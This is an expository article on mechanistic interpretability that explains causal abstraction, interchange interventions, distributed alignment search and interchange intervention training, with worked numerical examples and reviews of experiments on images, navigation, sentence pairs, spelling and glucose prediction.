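# Training models to be interpretable under intervention, and whether this distorts what is studied

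## Interventions inside a network and the claim that it implements an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers, and to state the result as an algorithm that a person can follow. Most of this research studies networks trained in the usual way. A smaller body of work adds a training objective that rewards the network for having an internal structure that matches an algorithm chosen in advance, so that swapping or setting internal values has the effects the algorithm predicts. Such a network ought to be easier to understand and check. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from it about networks trained in the usual way, or even about the same network when no one is intervening. The disagreement depends on what it means to say that a network implements an algorithm.

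### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and sends the results to the next layer. These results are the layer's activations, and a single position in a layer is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

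Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can write out every vector, function and weight, but they lack a description in terms that people understand. To connect the low-level facts to such a description, the paper describes both the network and the candidate algorithm as causal models.

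A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and one equation per variable that fixes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. A person might do this by adding the first two and then the third. As a causal model, that procedure has two intermediate variables and an output:

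S₁ = x + y  
w = z  
S₂ = S₁ + w

On the input (1, 2, 3), S₁ is 3, w is 3 and the output S₂ is 6. A human-readable algorithm in this form is called the high-level model. The network is also a causal model, but a much larger one, in which the neurons are the variables and the weights determine the equations.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting S₁ to 10 on the input (1, 2, 3) gives the output 13. Interventions can distinguish between algorithms that produce the same output on every input. For example, an algorithm that adds y and z first always gives the same output as the model above, but it has no variable S₁ to set.

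### One interchange intervention, with numbers

Setting S₁ to 10 is easy in the high-level model but hard in the network, because nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations represents 10, or whether any does. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying activations from the network's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base.

For example, the base input could be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, S₁ on the source is 4 + 5 = 9, and putting that value into the run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether a group of neurons L₁ in the network carries x + y, a researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations at L₁. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations at L₁ with the recorded ones, and lets the later layers compute the output. If the output is 12, the network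 and the algorithm agree on this intervention.

One match is weak evidence, especially with these two inputs. They differ by 3 in every position, so a location that carried y + z would also give 12. A walk-through from Stanford AI Lab keeps the same source but uses the base (1, 3, 5), for which x + y gives a different output from every other candidate. The table lists the output for each quantity L₁ might carry, assuming the rest of the network correctly adds whatever is missing.

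| What L₁ carries | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

The claim that a network implements an algorithm is a claim about all such swaps. It also depends on an alignment, which assigns parts of the network to variables of the high-level model. Write H for the high-level model, N for the network, V for an intermediate variable of H, and Π(V) for the neurons aligned with V. Let H(b | V ← s) stand for the output of H on the base b when V takes the value it has on the source s, and likewise for N. In the formulation of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*,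 H is a causal abstraction of N, as far as V is concerned, when

H(b | V ← s) = κ( N(b | Π(V) ← s) ) for every pair of inputs b and s.

The function κ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for example by picking the answer with the highest score. On this view, H is a faithful interpretation when the equation holds for all pairs, meaning that it describes how the network reaches its outputs, whereas a merely plausible account would only predict them.

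The general definition is stricter. It requires a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, such that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm:

τ( N(x | i) ) = H( τ(x) | τ(i) ) for every input x and intervention i.

The claim that a network implements an algorithm covers intermediate values as well as outputs. In practice, researchers compare only outputs, so a high-level model can pass the test even if it contains a variable that never affects its output.

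Complete agreement is rare in large networks. The usual measure is therefore interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs for which the equation holds:

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1{ H(b | V ← s) = κ( N(b | Π(V) ← s) ) }, summed over the pairs (b, s) in D.

Here D is the set of pairs, |D| is the number of pairs, and 1{…} equals 1 when the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

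A network can have perfect accuracy on its task and a lower interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs p and q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs true when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs, because the sum is 1.05 for (1, 1) and at most 0.55 for the others. The high-level model stores p in one variable and q in another, aligned with h₁ and h₂. When the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0) and the first variable is swapped, the high-level model has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it outputs true. The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so it outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

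Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found that intermediate scores are hard to interpret even on simple addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without error. They then searched each layer for the possible partial sums. They could locate x, y and z separately up to layer 4, and only the finished total at layer 11. In the layers between, x + y scored better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model can see x but not z while it processes y. But no partial sum fitted completely in any of these layers, and the model seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

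Only the hypothesis that the location carries x + y + z had a perfect score at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. It makes no claim about intermediate steps, so its perfect score is no achievement. They also ask whether an accuracy of 70% means that an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading. On a second task, with expressions such as "not (X and Y)", all their rival hypotheses reached 80% over the full set of inputs, so that score could not distinguish between them. They therefore propose applying different high-level models to different inputs. In one comparison on the logic task, no single hypothesis held without exception on more than half of the inputs, while a combination of two did so on 75%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also divides the inputs into a region where an interpretation works and one where it fails, rather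 than reporting a single figure for both.

### What interventions add to probes and ablation

An older method is to train a probe, a separate and usually small model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the addition network also stored x + y in a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe would recover the sum from that neuron perfectly, but an interchange intervention on the neuron would not change the output.

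The gap is large in real networks as well. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced the addition example, trained the language model BERT to judge how one sentence bears on another when both contain words like "every", "some" and "no". They looked for the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. Probes recovered it at nearly every location they examined, and this remained true after correcting for the probes' capacity to learn arbitrary labels. Interchange interventions found only a few locations where the relation affected the answer.

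Ablation is a less precise kind of intervention. It replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or the value from another input to see what depends on that component. Researchers use it to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that performs a given task. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives. *Causal Abstraction* notes that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. Zeroing L₁ in the addition network might ruin the answer, which would show that L₁ matters but not that it carries x + y, because a zero activation need not represent zero or any other number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while an interchange intervention tests whether it is sufficient.

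### Testing a finished network: distributed alignment search

All these tests depend on the alignment, and a poor choice can hide structure that is there. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with another AND network. Its hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees: h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q. The output is true when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs false where the algorithm outputs true. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly p and the second exactly q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is true. In these rotated coordinates, the network passes the test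 on every pair of base and source inputs.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. Let h be the n activations of a layer, and let R be a matrix with k rows that are perpendicular directions of length one. The swap becomes

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ( R·h_source − R·h_base ).

The layer takes its value along the k chosen directions from the source and keeps everything else from the base. The method then adjusts R by gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, until the outputs after the swap match those of the high-level model as closely as possible. The network's weights stay frozen. R is an alignment map, a function that re-expresses a layer's activations before anyone assigns parts of them to variables.

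Geiger and colleagues tried the method on small networks that decide whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal, written (w = x) = (y = z). The natural algorithm first computes the two inner equalities. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the search found directions for these two variables with 100% accuracy, measured on the pairs used to fit the rotation. The best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Alignments with the rival hypothesis, that the layer only stores the identity of the first object, were no more accurate than guessing.

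A second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. It used BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the answer depends on whether one word entails the other and whether the sentence contains a negation. The search again reached 100%, with one variable for entailment and one for negation. But a further search inside the directions that seemed to hold the entailment relation showed that they split almost perfectly, at up to 98%, into the identities of the two words. At that point, the network had stored the information needed to work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. The same follow-up search failed in the equality networks, which supports the simpler reading that those networks store the relation itself.

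Distributed alignment search is now used on much larger networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits it with making interchange interventions practical for large language models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama, Meta's family of language models, to study how it reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle. The method's flexibility makes it useful but is also a risk, because under mild conditions a sufficiently unrestricted alignment map can provably fit any algorithm to any network. Allowing only rotations is a strong restriction by comparison.

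### Changing the network so that it passes

Distributed alignment search adjusts the alignment while the network stays fixed, but the same comparison can also be used to train the network. In interchange intervention training, researchers fix the high-level model and the alignment, perform swaps, and adjust the weights whenever the network's output after a swap differs from the algorithm's. The AND network with 81.25% accuracy on swaps needed only one such update. The main weight into h₁ rose from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the one into h₂ from 0.50 to about 0.55, with small changes at the output. The network then matched the algorithm on all 32 swaps, and its answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same.

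In a frozen network, a high score is evidence of what training for the task happened to produce. After interchange intervention training, it mainly confirms that the optimisation succeeded. That can be useful to someone who needs a network with a particular structure for reasons of safety or fairness, because they can train for that structure and check the result. But most of the models that people want to understand were trained only for their tasks. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or a training loss designed around interpretability. Someone who trains a network to be interpretable and then studies it could be wrong about three things.

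One is computation that the algorithm omits. An alignment seldom covers the whole network. The neurons it assigns to no variable, the unaligned part, still process the base input during a swap, and no one tests them directly. Suppose the addition network has a second route to the answer that bypasses L₁. Training penalises that route if it overrides a swap at L₁, but not if it has an effect only when it agrees with L₁, or only on inputs that the training never included. An abstraction is supposed to leave things out, but this is a problem when the omitted part affects outputs that the algorithm is meant to explain.

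A different worry is that the structure shows only in artificial states. The natural distribution of a network is the set of internal states that it reaches on real inputs, without intervention. In the AND network, the failed swap above created the state h₁ = 0.45, h₂ = 0.5, which lies outside this distribution because the only input with h₁ = 0.45 is (1, 0), and it has h₂ = 0.05. All six failures involved states that no input produces, so the update corrected the network's behaviour only under intervention. A critic can say that the network's ordinary behaviour became no more algorithmic. *Inducing Causal Structure* supports the reply that having a causal structure is just a matter of what would happen under interventions, in which case the update did change the mechanism. The two sides disagree about whether states that a network never reaches on real inputs matter to an explanation of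 it.

Finally, the results may not carry over to ordinary models. When GPT-2 small was trained only to add, it had several layers in which no partial sum fitted all inputs. A network trained to hold x + y in one place would not have such layers, so an interpretability tool that worked well on it might still fail on GPT-2. Similarly, researchers discovered that BERT stored two words rather than a relation because they had left its weights alone. Had they trained it to store the relation, it might have done so, and they would have learned nothing about what BERT does without that training.

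## Interchange intervention training on three tasks

Training a network to follow an algorithm under intervention requires a correct answer for every swap. In *Inducing Causal Structure*, Geiger and colleagues made the same swap in the high-level model and used its output as the label. They tested the method on images, navigation commands and pairs of sentences.

### The loss and how it reaches both runs

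Each training step performs the same interchange intervention on both models, with a base input b, a source input s and a variable V of the high-level model. A loss function measures how far the two outputs differ. Summed over pairs of inputs, the objective is

L(θ) = Σ Loss( H(b | V ← s), N_θ(b | Π(V) ← s) ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and, as before, Π(V) for the neurons aligned with V. In all three experiments, Loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. The function κ, which translates the network's output into an answer in the definition of causal abstraction, drops out because cross-entropy works on the raw scores. Training also includes the ordinary loss on the task, so the network still learns from normal examples.

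Someone who tests a finished network can treat the copied activations as fixed numbers. During training they depend on the weights, because the same network produced them when it ran on the source. Suppose that the aligned neurons all lie in one layer. Write a_V(s) for their activations on the source, and a_R(b) for the activations of the rest of the layer on the base. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight w below that layer then has two parts:

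∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a_V · ∂a_V(s)/∂w + ∂L/∂a_R · ∂a_R(b)/∂w.

The gradient through the source run changes how the network encodes V, while the gradient through the base run changes how it processes everything else. Weights above the intervened layer act only after the swap, so they receive a single ordinary update.

### One update to the AND network

The two-neuron AND network is small enough to work through by hand. As before, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and the output is true when the score z = h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. After a swap, h₁ and h₂ may come from different inputs. The high-level model outputs true when the input that supplies h₁ has p = 1 and the input that supplies h₂ has q = 1. The table gives z for each of the four combinations of these p and q values, before and after one training update, calculated from the published weights.

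| Input behind h₁ | Input behind h₂ | z before | z after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Each combination arises in two of the 32 swaps, once for each variable, so the last three rows account for all six failures. Four of the six are exact ties at the threshold. If the network counted a tie as true, its interchange intervention accuracy before any training would be 93.75% rather than 81.25%. The correct output is false on the other 24 swaps, and z is at most −0.40 on all of them.

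Geiger and colleagues train on the swap that copies h₁ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). Their published weights match one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for a yes-or-no answer). At z = −0.05 the network gives "true" a probability of 0.4875, and the label is 1. Each parameter therefore moves by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4875) = 0.05125, multiplied by the derivative of z with respect to that parameter.

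This derivative is 1 for the bias, so the bias goes from −1 to −0.9488. The weight from p to h₁ goes from 0.45 to 0.5012, because p is 1 on the source. The weight from q to h₂ goes from 0.50 to 0.5512, because q is 1 on the base. The two cross-weights stay at 0.05, because q is 0 on the source and p is 0 on the base. The output weights rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The weights into h₁ get their gradient only from the source run, and the weights into h₂ only from the base run. In a deeper network, a weight that feeds both h₁ and h₂ would receive updates from both runs.

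All 32 swaps are now correct, but the update seems to have changed the network's margins rather than its algorithm. The network still adds two numbers and compares the sum with a threshold. Before the update, h₁ was already at most 0.05 when p was 0 and at least 0.45 when p was 1, so it separated the two cases cleanly, and h₂ did the same for q. After the update, h₁ still carries a small trace of q, because the cross-weights did not move. The change to the bias alone would have been enough to fix the failing swaps. With the old weights and the new bias, the worst of them has a score of 0.95 − 0.9488 = 0.0012, just above zero.

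It therefore seems more accurate to say the update changed the margins. By the definition of causal abstraction, the network did start implementing the algorithm, but the definition compares outputs after swaps, and lowering a threshold by 5% can change those outputs without changing what the neurons represent. The failing swaps create hybrid states that no input produces, so how much this matters depends partly on how much weight one gives to those states.

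### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. They assume a loss function that is never negative and equals zero only when the label matches the network's translated output. If the loss summed over all pairs of inputs is zero, then every term is zero, so the two models agree on every swap of V, as causal abstraction requires.

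The converse does not hold. The AND network passes every swap after its update, but its loss on the swap used for training is still 0.63, down from 0.72. With cross-entropy, a loss term reaches zero only if the network gives the label a probability of exactly 1, which no finite score achieves. In practice, researchers therefore don't rely on the guarantee directly, but train until the loss is low and then measure interchange intervention accuracy on a sample of pairs.

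Because cross-entropy never reaches zero, it keeps rewarding larger effects even after the outputs agree. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied the consequences for distributed alignment search, which fits directions in a frozen network, usually with the same loss. On a movie-review task, they swapped a single learned direction in the last internal state of six small language models. This moved the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they replaced cross-entropy with a squared error aimed at the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They did not train any network weights, so it remains open whether interchange intervention training also produces variables with exaggerated effects.

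The guarantee has other limits. It applies to one variable at a time, with the other intermediate variables computed as usual, so it does not cover swapping two variables at once from different sources. Unaligned parts can also still compute the answer by another route. *InterpBench* (2024), a set of test networks, addresses this with an extra loss term. Finally, the guarantee requires every pair of inputs, but the experiments could train only on samples.

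### Handwritten digits and typed interventions

The image task is MNIST pointer-value retrieval. Each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The high-level model has one variable for each of the four digits and a rule that selects the answer, but it does not specify how to recognise a digit.

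The training set deliberately omits every grid with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. All ten digits still appear somewhere, so a network that learned digits and pointers separately could handle the missing combinations at test time. The network is ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer into quadrants and aligned each quadrant with the digit directly below it. Other divisions of the layer did not work, nor did layers closer to the output.

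An ordinary interchange intervention copies a variable's value from the source into the same variable in the base. All four digit variables can take the same values, however, so they have the same type, and the high-level model also defines what should happen when a value moves from one variable to another. A typed intervention makes such a move:

H(b | V′ ← V(s)), matched with N(b | Π(V′) ← Π(V)(s)).

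For example, suppose the base grid has 2 and 7 in its top row and 1 and 5 in its bottom row. The pointer is 2, so the answer is 7. If the source has a 3 at the bottom left, copying that 3 into the top right of the base changes the answer to 3, and the network must learn to output 3. An ordinary swap could not have taught this, because no training grid has a 3 at the top right to copy.

Geiger and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives that use the same high-level model. In multi-task training, they train a small linear classifier to recover each digit from its quadrant and use the classifier's errors to adjust the network as well. In data augmentation, they paste a random quadrant of one image over a random quadrant of another and use the high-level model to label the result. The table gives accuracy in percent.

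| Training | Task, training set | Task, test set | Interventions, training set | Interventions, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Interchange interventions, untyped | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Interchange interventions, typed | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
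| Typed interventions and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

The untyped version had the highest intervention accuracy on the training set, yet it failed on the test set almost as completely as standard training. A network can therefore match an algorithm on nearly every swap among training inputs without having learned to follow it on new inputs. Anyone who reports interchange intervention accuracy needs to say which inputs the pairs came from.

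The same row makes the comparison with multi-task training less favourable to the method than it looks. Neither the untyped version nor multi-task training trains the network to treat a 3 at the bottom left like a 3 at the top right, and both fail. The typed version may do better because it moves digits between positions, rather than because it uses interventions. Data augmentation also moves digits, using cut-out images, and its test accuracy is only three points lower than the typed version's. Geiger and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs on this task, so it is hard to judge how reliable that difference is.

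There is also a reason to expect the two methods to behave alike here. Each position in an early convolutional layer responds only to a small patch of the image, so swapping a quadrant of that layer is similar to swapping a quadrant of the image. Geiger and colleagues cite this locality to explain why even the standard network passed 88.80% of the interventions on the training set.

### Navigation commands

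The variables in ReaSCAN, a synthetic navigation task, are further from the input. The network receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a grid containing an agent and several objects, and must produce a sequence of actions. The high-level model reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target on the grid, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and outputs the actions.

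Geiger and colleagues used a network with a convolutional part for the grid and recurrent parts for the command and the actions. The network represents the noun in the command with 75 numbers, and they assigned 25 of these each to size, colour and shape. They also split the 100 numbers from which the network starts generating actions in half, with one half for each distance. These divisions are arbitrary, and nothing in ordinary training would make the network follow them.

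Each of the four test sets requires something that training left out. The colour split withholds yellow squares, although yellow circles and red squares occur in training. The size split withholds small cylinders. The direction split withholds targets to the south-west of the agent, and the length split withholds action sequences longer than ten steps. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly correct, first in ordinary runs and then after interventions, averaged over three training runs.

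| Training | Colour | Size | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| Interchange interventions | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| Both | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

The size split is the best evidence in the paper that interventions add something to multi-task training. Both methods use the same intermediate values, but interventions raised accuracy by 24 points over standard training, while multi-task training did not raise it. On colour, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between runs. On direction and length, neither method did well alone, and combining them did much better but was still wrong most of the time.

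The combined effect may occur because the classifier trains the chosen neurons to contain the right value, while the interventions train the later layers to use it. Even so, the combined network passed only 11.79% of the interventions on the direction split and 8.49% on the length split, too few for the high-level model to describe what the network does on those inputs.

### Pairs of sentences

In MQNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" is contradicted by "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The 12-layer BERT model had reached about 90% on this task with ordinary fine-tuning, and an earlier analysis with interchange interventions found that it partly represented the relations between matching phrases. Geiger and colleagues thought that teaching it to represent those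 relations fully would enable it to solve the task completely.

Geiger and colleagues' high-level model has a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases with their objects. In the example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The model combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences to get the answer. Geiger and colleagues aligned the variable with the activations above the first sentence's verb, and tried six layers. They trained on a million pairs of examples per pass, and tried to ensure that about half of the swaps would change the correct answer, since a swap that doesn't change it gives little information about the variable.

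With the variable at layer 6 or later, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the task and the interventions. Aligning the variable with one of the first few layers gave lower accuracy on the task. This is plausible, because the network has to gather information from both sentences before it can relate their phrases.

Data augmentation, which replaced the verb phrases of one example with those of another, also gave essentially perfect answers, but the resulting network had very low interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues conclude that their method is necessary for a network that is both accurate and interpretable. The result supports only the narrower claim that augmentation did not put the relation at the location they had chosen in advance. The network might have stored it at another word's position or spread it over several positions. They tested only a fixed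 alignment. Distributed alignment search, which can look for a variable in a trained network, did not yet exist.

### The case for training in the structure

Geiger and colleagues argue that the method makes networks more interpretable and better at generalising. They say that the higher the interchange intervention accuracy, the more justified a person is in reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network. They argue that the method helps generalisation because people often know something about the causal structure of a problem, and this knowledge can make up for gaps in the training data.

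The experiments support the generalisation claim, though unevenly. A network trained with interventions, usually together with multi-task training, had the best test accuracy on the image and navigation tasks and tied with augmentation for the best on the sentence task. Augmentation may achieve nearly as much with less effort when a variable corresponds to a piece of the input that someone can cut out and paste elsewhere. The internal swap seems more useful for a quantity such as the distance to a target, which has no corresponding piece, but the paper does not report an augmentation result for the navigation task to test this.

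For interpretability, the benefit over augmentation is that, after successful training, a researcher can find the relation between two phrases at a known layer and word, and can change it with a predictable result. This is useful, but it does not show that the other networks lack interpretable structure. The standard networks scored low on ReaSCAN partly because their training did not specify which 25 numbers to use for colour.

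The results also depend on choices that the theory does not determine. Geiger and colleagues found that both the alignment and the way inputs were paired affected performance on ReaSCAN, and they left the question of pairing to later work.

### Later uses

*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied typed interventions to spelling. Most language models divide text into tokens longer than a letter, so they have no direct access to individual letters. Huang and colleagues trained T5-small, a pretrained language model, to keep each letter in its own block of 16 numbers. When reversing "abc", for instance, the network should output "cba". If the block for the "d" in "def" replaces the block for the "c", the network should output "dba". Because these swaps can move a letter to a different position, the network learns a representation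 of "d" that does not depend on its position.

Interchange intervention training raised accuracy at reversing strings from 49.29% to 59.72% on words made of tokens from the training set. On unseen tokens it rose from 0.25% to 28.01%, and accuracy at unscrambling words rose from 2.91% to 72.63%. A model that reads text letter by letter still did far better at reversal, with 99.09% on unseen tokens. When the right spelling of a word depended on its context, the network trained with interventions reached 46.55%, compared with 36.59% for the same model without them and 33.66% for the letter-by-letter model.

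Huang and colleagues use an unusual procedure to score the network on unseen tokens. They feed it familiar tokens in place of the unseen one, then overwrite the blocks with an average representation of each letter they want, so the network answers while under intervention. This makes direct practical use of structure that responds predictably when someone sets its values. However, the scores therefore measure the training and the procedure together, and the untrained baseline could not use the procedure. Huang and colleagues also warn that if the high-level model contains a bias, the training is likely to amplify it.

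Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used a medical simulator as the high-level model. Its 13 equations describe how glucose and insulin move through the body of a patient with type 1 diabetes. They built a network with one module per equation, connected like the variables in the simulator, and trained it to predict blood glucose after breakfast. Because the network predicts in one step, they compressed the simulator's time steps into one and removed terms that created feedback loops. They used 160 generated patients for training and 40 for validation, and tested on the simulator's original 30. The table shows the mean squared error over ten runs, in (mg/dL)², with the standard deviation in brackets.

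| Minutes after the meal | Interchange intervention training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 255.6 (63.8) | 301.5 (118.2) |
| 45 | 538.6 (133.2) | 560.3 (126.2) |
| 60 | 885.2 (175.1) | 981.1 (327.4) |
| 120 | 643.0 (85.9) | 704.5 (202.8) |

The method had better average results at every horizon, and its results varied much less between runs at three of the four. But the gains are small. In Esponera and Cinà's table, the typical error fell by about 1.4 and 0.5 mg/dL at the two shortest horizons. They describe these reductions as about 16 and 23 mg/dL, but those figures are close to the size of the errors that remain. They did not test the differences for statistical significance because the sample was too small.

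With the simulator's feedback terms restored, the original network still did better with interventions, but a version with smaller modules did worse at three of the four horizons. A version with no connections between its modules had a lower mean squared error with interventions at all four horizons, even though it cannot reproduce the simulator's causal structure. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from something other than that structure, such as the additional training signal.

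Esponera and Cinà also suggest breaking down the intervention loss by module to see which parts of the simulator the network has captured poorly. The modules for glucose in the blood and tissues had the highest losses at the 30-minute horizon, at 1.30 and 1.33 mg/dL. Most of the others had losses of 1.21, with standard deviations of about 1, so the differences are too small to diagnose much. One would expect such uniform losses if swapping most of the modules hardly affected the prediction.

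*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses training on interventions, but without a high-level algorithm. Tang and colleagues trained language models to report their own internal values, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when Tang and colleagues overwrote the neuron's activation, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the value from the surrounding text.

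Tang and colleagues then added a loss that trained the model to report the neuron's new value when they replaced it at random. This corrected most of the failures without making ordinary reports less accurate. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was larger on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, which suggests that the link to the neuron also helped when its value was not replaced. Ablating attention heads, the components that move information between words, showed that the models used overlapping but different sets of heads to report natural and replaced values. The ability extended to new positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

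## Computation in the parts the training does not touch

Interchange intervention training never swaps the unaligned parts of a network, so the loss affects them only indirectly. Gupta and colleagues, who built the test networks in *InterpBench*, found that these parts can therefore affect the answer even when the network passes every swap of its aligned parts.

### A zero loss with two nodes left over

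Their example is a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is aligned. A node is any component the researcher treats as a single unit. Suppose the aligned node V holds 3x + 2, the unaligned nodes U₁ and U₂ hold x and −x, and the network outputs the sum of all three. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Nodes taken from the source | V | U₁ | U₂ | Network's output | Output if only V matters |
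|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 17 | 1 | −1 | 17 | 17 |
| U₁ | 5 | 5 | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| U₂ | 5 | 1 | −5 | 1 | 5 |
| U₁ and U₂ | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |

The network's output is correct on every ordinary input, because x and −x cancel. It is also correct after every swap of V, so the interchange intervention loss is zero. But swapping U₁ alone changes the output by s − b, the difference between source and base, and no variable in the high-level model can account for this change.

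The zero loss guarantees that swapping both unaligned nodes together does not change the output. Starting from input 1 and swapping in U₁ and U₂ from input 5 puts the network in the same state as starting from input 5 and swapping in V from input 1, which the training already covers. In a network this simple, zero loss on all pairs therefore means that the unaligned nodes together have no effect on the output as long as their values all come from the same input. The training does not constrain what happens when their values come from different inputs.

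### The strictness loss

Strict interchange intervention training adds a term that swaps unaligned nodes as well. If U is an unaligned node and y_b is the correct output for the base, the strictness loss is

L_strict(θ) = Σ Loss( y_b, N_θ(b | U ← s) ), summed over pairs of inputs b and s.

The network must still give the right answer for the base after U takes its value from the source. In the example, with squared error, this loss is (s − b)² for either unaligned node, and it reaches zero only if the network stops using those nodes. Training combines this loss with the interchange intervention loss and the ordinary task loss.

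To measure the result, Gupta and colleagues define the effect of a node as the share of pairs for which swapping it makes the output wrong:

effect(U) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1{ N(b | U ← s) ≠ y_b }, summed over the pairs (b, s) in D.

They trained small transformers on 16 tasks, such as removing repeated tokens or reporting what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For each task, the high-level model was a program already compiled into a transformer with known parts. They aligned each attention head in the compiled transformer with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of a new network. The new network had up to four heads per layer, so some of its heads were not aligned with anything.

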